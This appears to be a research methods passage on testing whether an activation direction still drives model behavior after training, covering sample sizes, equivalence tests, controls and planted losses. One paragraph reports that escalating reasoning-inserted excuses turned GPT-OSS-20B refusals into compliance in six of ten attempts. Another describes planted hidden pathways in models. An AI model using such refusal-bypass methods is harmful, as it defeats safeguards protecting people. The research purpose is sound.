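If training removes all of the effect, the rate stays at 60% with or without ablation. The sum is then 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.93 and d is 0.30, so n is about 81. If training halves the effect, ablation lowers the rate from 60% to 45%, d is 0.15, and n rises to about 327, or roughly 1,300 replies in total. Detecting the loss of a quarter of the effect takes about 1,290 prompts per condition. For this starting effect, the smallest fractional loss the test can reliably detect is about 9/√n.

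The tests need far more prompts when the starting effect is weak. In the base Llama model that Du and colleagues tested, ablating the refusal direction lowered refusals from 21% to 17%. Even if nothing else changed, detecting the complete loss of that effect would take about 3,100 prompts per condition, and they used 100.

If each model is tested separately, a significant effect before training and a nonsignificant one afterward are only weak evidence of a loss. With 40 prompts per condition, the original 30-point effect comes out significant about 80% of the time, and a 15-point effect only 27% of the time. If training halved the effect, the tests would therefore usually give this result. Yet the difference between the two effects would be 15 points with a standard error of 15, which is little evidence of any change.

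Reblitz-Richardson calls this kind of comparison the overlap fallacy and gives an example from their own research. With 11 pairs of prompts, a patch restricted to moral features seemed to differ in kind from the full patch. With 23 pairs and a direct comparison of effect sizes, the restricted patch simply moved refusals less.

### Pairing, repeated prompts and training seeds

Using the same prompts in all four conditions can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing the difference on each question rather than comparing two averages. In the best case, the model always gives its most likely reply, ablation only turns the behavior off, and ablation after training affects only prompts it affected before. If the effect falls from 30 points to 15, it then falls by 1 on 15% of the prompts and doesn't change on the rest. The variance of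 this change is 0.13 instead of 0.94, so 45 prompts are enough, instead of the 327 needed with separate samples.

The gain is smaller when the model samples its replies, because two replies to one prompt can differ by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness is typically larger than the variation between questions, so averaging many replies to each question lets a paired comparison detect differences several times smaller. For a one-word answer, the researcher can record the probability the model assigns to that word, which has no sampling noise.

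A more efficient analysis also reduces the number of runs needed. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) patched 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, and recovered about 97% of the clean behavior. Showing with 95% confidence that the true figure was at least 90% took 102 runs with a method that adapts to the observed variance, and 1,875 with one that assumes only that every score lies between 0 and 1. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, both methods stay valid if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops once they are clear.

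These numbers are low partly because the recovery was nearly complete and varied little. Asiaee also sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, which would be a poor choice for a direction that may have lost its role. If half the prompts score 0.2 and half score −0.2, the average is 0, but this adjustment raises it to 0.1, so a direction with no net influence would seem to have kept some. Allowing a wider range, such as −1 to 2, and rescaling it would avoid most of this error.

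Several replies to the same question aren't independent evidence. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ran five episodes per question and calculated its uncertainty by resampling whole questions. If episodes about one question have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what independent episodes would give, so 500 episodes on 100 questions give about as much precision as 167 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error is half its proper size, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a 33% rate.

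Choosing the layer with the largest measured effect can make the effect appear to shrink after training when it hasn't. Suppose a model has 32 layers, ablation has a true effect of 10 points at each one, and each measurement has a standard error of 5. The largest of the 32 measured effects will be about 20 points on average. If training doesn't change the true effect, a second test at that layer will probably give a result near 10, which looks like a loss of half. Remeasuring the effect in the original model at the chosen layer, using new prompts, removes this bias.

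Testing more prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. This variation doesn't matter if the question is whether one particular model still uses a direction. But a claim that a readout reward weakens directions is about a training method, and two runs that differ only in their random seed may have different effects. Suppose the ablation effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting a 15-point difference between models trained with the reward and control models then takes about seven runs of each kind, even if every run is measured perfectly. The actual number is slightly higher because the researcher has to estimate the variation from so few runs.

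*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) shows how this can change a conclusion. It measured the changes caused by post-training against 15 comparisons that reflected run-to-run noise. Supervised fine-tuning produced a change far outside the range of those comparisons. Only one of the reinforcement learning runs fell outside it, and only slightly. According to the paper, a study of a single checkpoint could have reported an effect 20 standard deviations from chance and left readers to credit reinforcement learning, even though a comparison with chance can't identify which stage of training was responsible.

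### Showing that an effect is small

If ablation has no significant effect after training, the direction may have lost its role, or the test may have been too weak. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes confusing the two as a persistent error across the natural sciences. The standard remedy is equivalence testing, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. The researcher sets a margin in advance, equal to the smallest effect that would matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject effects above the margin and one to reject effects below its negative. The effect counts as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between these two limits.

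Suppose ablation lowered the behavior by 30 points before training and lowers it by 4 points afterward, with a standard error of 5. The remaining effect isn't statistically significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from −4 to 12 points. The researcher can conclude that less than half the original effect remains, because 12 is below 15, but not that less than a tenth remains, because 12 is above 3. If the true effect after training is zero, the test needs about 183 prompts per condition for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within 15 points of zero, and about 4,570 for showing that it is within 3.

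Controls can help set the margin. *Making two action heads agree* (2026), a study of robot control, included comparisons where the true effect had to be zero by construction. Measurement error alone could produce apparent effects of up to 1.44% in these comparisons, and the smallest effect the study treated as real was 5.93%, so it set the margin at 2%. For a direction used as a reward, the equivalent control is an intervention known to have no effect, measured with the same prompts and scoring.

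A study that didn't choose a margin in advance can still report the tightest bound its data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports both this kind of bound and the smallest effect the test had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors. It also warns that a bound chosen after the fact rules out larger effects but doesn't establish equivalence. It calls one replication inconclusive because the bound was so wide.

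A narrow interval can also be misleading when the behavior has little room to change. If only 1% of a trained model's replies are toxic, ablation can't lower that rate by more than one point, so the test will pass with any margin larger than that, whatever the direction does. For this reason, *Making two action heads agree* divides the effect by the largest possible effect. When that maximum is close to zero, the test can't show whether the direction still drives the behavior.

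### Checking that the intervention worked

All these calculations assume that the intervention changed the concept and little else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used probes trained on separate data to measure an intervention's *completeness* and *selectivity*. Completeness is how closely the probe's reading of the target concept matches the intended result, and selectivity is how little the reading of another concept changes.

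If an intervention is supposed to change a noun from singular to plural, and the probe then assigns "plural" a probability of 80%, completeness is 0.8. If the intervention is supposed to remove the concept, the probe should instead read 50% for each value. A reading of 80% to 20% is 0.3 away from that target. The formula doubles this distance because the largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Selectivity measures the effect on other concepts. If the reading of another concept moves from 90% to 60%, and the largest possible change is 0.9, selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67. The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either one is low.

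Their test case was BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. The concept to change was the number of the subject, and the one to leave alone was the number of another noun just before the verb. These are the results at the final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the opposite value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
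| FGSM | Moves it to the opposite value, using a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the concept by repeated projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the concept by an optimized projection | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the difference in their results comes from how each method uses them. Canby and colleagues conclude that removing a concept is much less reliable than replacing its value. However, they point out that every subject is either singular or plural, so an activation with number removed is unlike anything the probe was trained on. The probe's confident readings of such activations may be errors rather than signs that the concept is still there. No method was reliable at every layer. Gradient-based methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three. *Inference Time Causal Probing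 in LLMs* (2026) has since used the same measures to test a newer method on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and the method reached perfect completeness in those tests.

Low completeness is acceptable when a test ablates one rewarded direction, because that ablation isn't meant to erase every copy of the concept. But when the researcher tries to erase the whole concept, completeness should be similar before and after training, since stronger interventions generally had larger effects on BERT's answers. An erasure that removes most of a concept from the original model but only a third of it from the trained one would affect the trained model less, even if both models relied on the concept equally.

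### Positive controls

An intervention can change an activation exactly as intended and still have no visible effect if no change at that location can affect behavior. A positive control rules this out by showing that some intervention there changes the outcome. Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Knocked Off Course*, used several positive controls in a study of models that steer a robot to follow a person. When a bump rotated the robot, a probe could usually read the direction of the rotation from the activation just before the model chose its next move. To test whether the model used this information, they mirrored the rotation in the simulator and patched activations from the mirrored run into the original one.

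The decoded direction alone carried under 3% of the mirrored rotation's effect on the next turn. This small share is informative because patching the whole activation at the final layer carried 63% to 100%. At an earlier layer of one model, OmTrackVLA, patching the whole activation carried only 1% of the effect on one dataset. Since nothing at that layer had much influence yet, the decoded direction's 0.1% there is not very informative.

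For steering, the positive control was a different direction, which represented where the person was. Steering along it changed the turn in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. It had no measurable effect in the other three, so Zlotnikov and colleagues draw no conclusion from those. In two of those three, the rotation direction had small but statistically significant effects that were no larger than those of random directions. Without the control, someone might have reported these two as evidence of a causal role and the third as evidence against one.

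A control can also test the same patch on a different outcome. One of Reblitz-Richardson's patches changed Llama's moral judgments consistently but its refusals erratically. The consistent effect on moral judgments was evidence that the patch worked. The problem with the refusal test was that the model already refused 83% to 100% of the requests, so the refusal rate could hardly rise. Calculations on saved data showed that a larger run of the same kind would not have helped.

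In another case, inserting text into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning to excuse a harmful request failed in all seven attempts to turn a refusal into compliance. This doesn't show that the refusals were irreversible, because zero successes in seven attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 40%. A later series with excuses of increasing strength succeeded in six of ten.

These controls show that a test can detect some effect, but not how small a loss it can detect, because the control's effect may be far larger than the loss in question.

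### Planting a loss of known size

A researcher can measure that by weakening the direction deliberately and checking which tests notice. The blinded weights described earlier provide a way to do this. In every later matrix W that reads the residual stream, replace W by

W(I − s·wwᵀ), with s between 0 and 1.

The product with h becomes Wh − s(w·h)Ww, so only a fraction 1 − s of the component along w reaches later layers. Setting s = 1 gives the fully blinded model. In the two-copy model, the effect of steering per unit falls from 2a to 2a(1 − s).

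The edit also shrinks the average readout m, which would give later layers an unfamiliar offset, so the researcher should add s·m·Ww to the matrix's output. Most transformers multiply each coordinate by a learned scale just before W. The researcher must fold that scale into W before the edit, or the edit will weaken the wrong direction. The behavior may also become rarer as s rises. Adding s(Ww)uᵀ, a partial version of the earlier handover to a second copy along u, prevents this.

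The researcher then runs each test many times at each value of s, with new prompts every time, and records how often it reports a loss. That proportion is the test's sensitivity. At s = 0 there is no loss, so any reports are false alarms. For the ablation effect of 30 points, with 200 separate prompts per condition and an effect that shrinks in proportion to s, the expected results are:

| Planted loss s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
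|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that report a loss | 5% | 20% | 59% | 91% | 99% |

A real curve could be lower, for example if self-repair or a nearly universal behavior hides part of the change. The most useful figure is the smallest loss s that each test detects at least 80% of the time. If that is 0.7 for ablation and 0.4 for steering, a null result from ablation does not rule out a loss of half the direction's influence, but steering would probably have detected it. The calibration plants a simple linear loss in one direction, but training may produce a messier change, which a test that detects the planted loss could still miss.

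This is a proposed design. No published study seems to have deliberately introduced a graded loss of this kind and compared how well ablation, patching and steering detect it.

### The nearest experiments

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways that let an intervention succeed for the wrong reason. They added units to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, and set each unit's threshold just above the highest value it reached on any test prompt, so the units stayed inactive in ordinary use but an intervention could activate them. They then reran each intervention with the pathway disabled to see whether its success had depended on the pathway.

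Searching for a direction by optimizing the patch's success usually found the hidden pathway. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of successful patches relied mainly on the planted units, except with one type of pathway that was harder to exploit. Patches that relied on the planted units were often closer to natural activations than patches that worked through the model's normal mechanism, so measuring that distance, as Grant and colleagues suggest, can't confirm that a patch used the normal mechanism.

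Liu and Chen proposed a better check, which restricts later neurons to their range on ordinary inputs and measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. They tested it on the planted pathways. It detected 80% to 94% of the cases where a patch succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual.

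Those detection rates affect how to interpret a later result, in which the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions in unmodified models. For pathways the check catches 80% of the time, this suggests that 1% or less of the successes relied on one. But the check would also flag 0.8% if 31% of the successes relied on pathways it catches only 2.6% of the time. A study of whether a direction has lost its causal role needs the same correction, and researchers can measure the detection rates for it only by planting a loss.

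Another approach is to train models whose mechanism is known in advance. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to carry out specified algorithms in specified components, and trained the other components not to affect the output, in order to evaluate methods for finding circuits. The same technique could produce two models that give identical answers but route a concept through different components, with the concept still readable from both places. A test of causal role should distinguish the two models.

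Two larger benchmarks use ordinary language models, so the correct internal mechanism isn't known. *RAVEL* (2024) scores methods on how well they change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods across four tasks and five models, partly by how well they find the variables that control behavior. A version of distributed alignment search did best in both. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial further improvements from nonlinear methods.

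These benchmarks give high scores for finding some part of the activation that controls the behavior, whereas a test of a rewarded direction must determine whether that fixed direction still controls it. A high score is also weaker evidence about the model's own mechanism than it may seem, because distributed alignment search was very good at finding the hidden pathways.

### What makes each test go wrong

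Some errors come from the intervention and others from the analysis. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave important choices unstated, including the replacement value and how they score the outcome. In this table, a missed loss means that the test overstates how much influence the direction has kept, and a false loss means that the test understates it.

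| Test | What goes wrong | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Training moves the readouts closer to zero, so zero ablation changes them less | False loss | Use each model's own mean |
| Ablation | The removal damages the model generally | Missed loss | Compare with random directions of equal variance |
| Ablation | A backup takes over only when the component is missing | False loss | Vary the strength of the ablation |
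| Patching | The patch works through a dormant pathway | Missed loss | Patch the parts of the direction separately |
| Patching | Training brings the two readouts closer together, so the later layers seem less responsive | False loss in later layers | Divide the effect by the change in the readout |
| Patching | The score cuts off negative values | Missed loss | Keep the full range |
| Steering | The dose is so large that even a weak direction changes the answer | Missed loss | Estimate the slope at natural doses |
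| Steering | Activations grow longer in training, so the old dose is relatively small | False loss | Report the dose relative to the readout's spread and the activation's length |
| Steering | The behavior peaks between the doses tested | False loss | Use several doses of both signs and count each kind of response |
| Any | The behavior is now very rare or nearly universal | False loss | Use logits, or prompts where both models vary |
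| Any | The researcher counts only flipped answers | Either | Record logits or probabilities |
| Any | The sample is too small to detect a partial loss | Missed loss | Calculate the sample size first and report the smallest detectable loss |
| Any | The effect is significant before training but not after | False loss | Test the difference between the effects |
| Any | The researcher picks the layer with the largest effect before training | False loss | Measure that effect again on new prompts |
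| Any | The comparison uses one training run | Either | Train several models with and without the reward |
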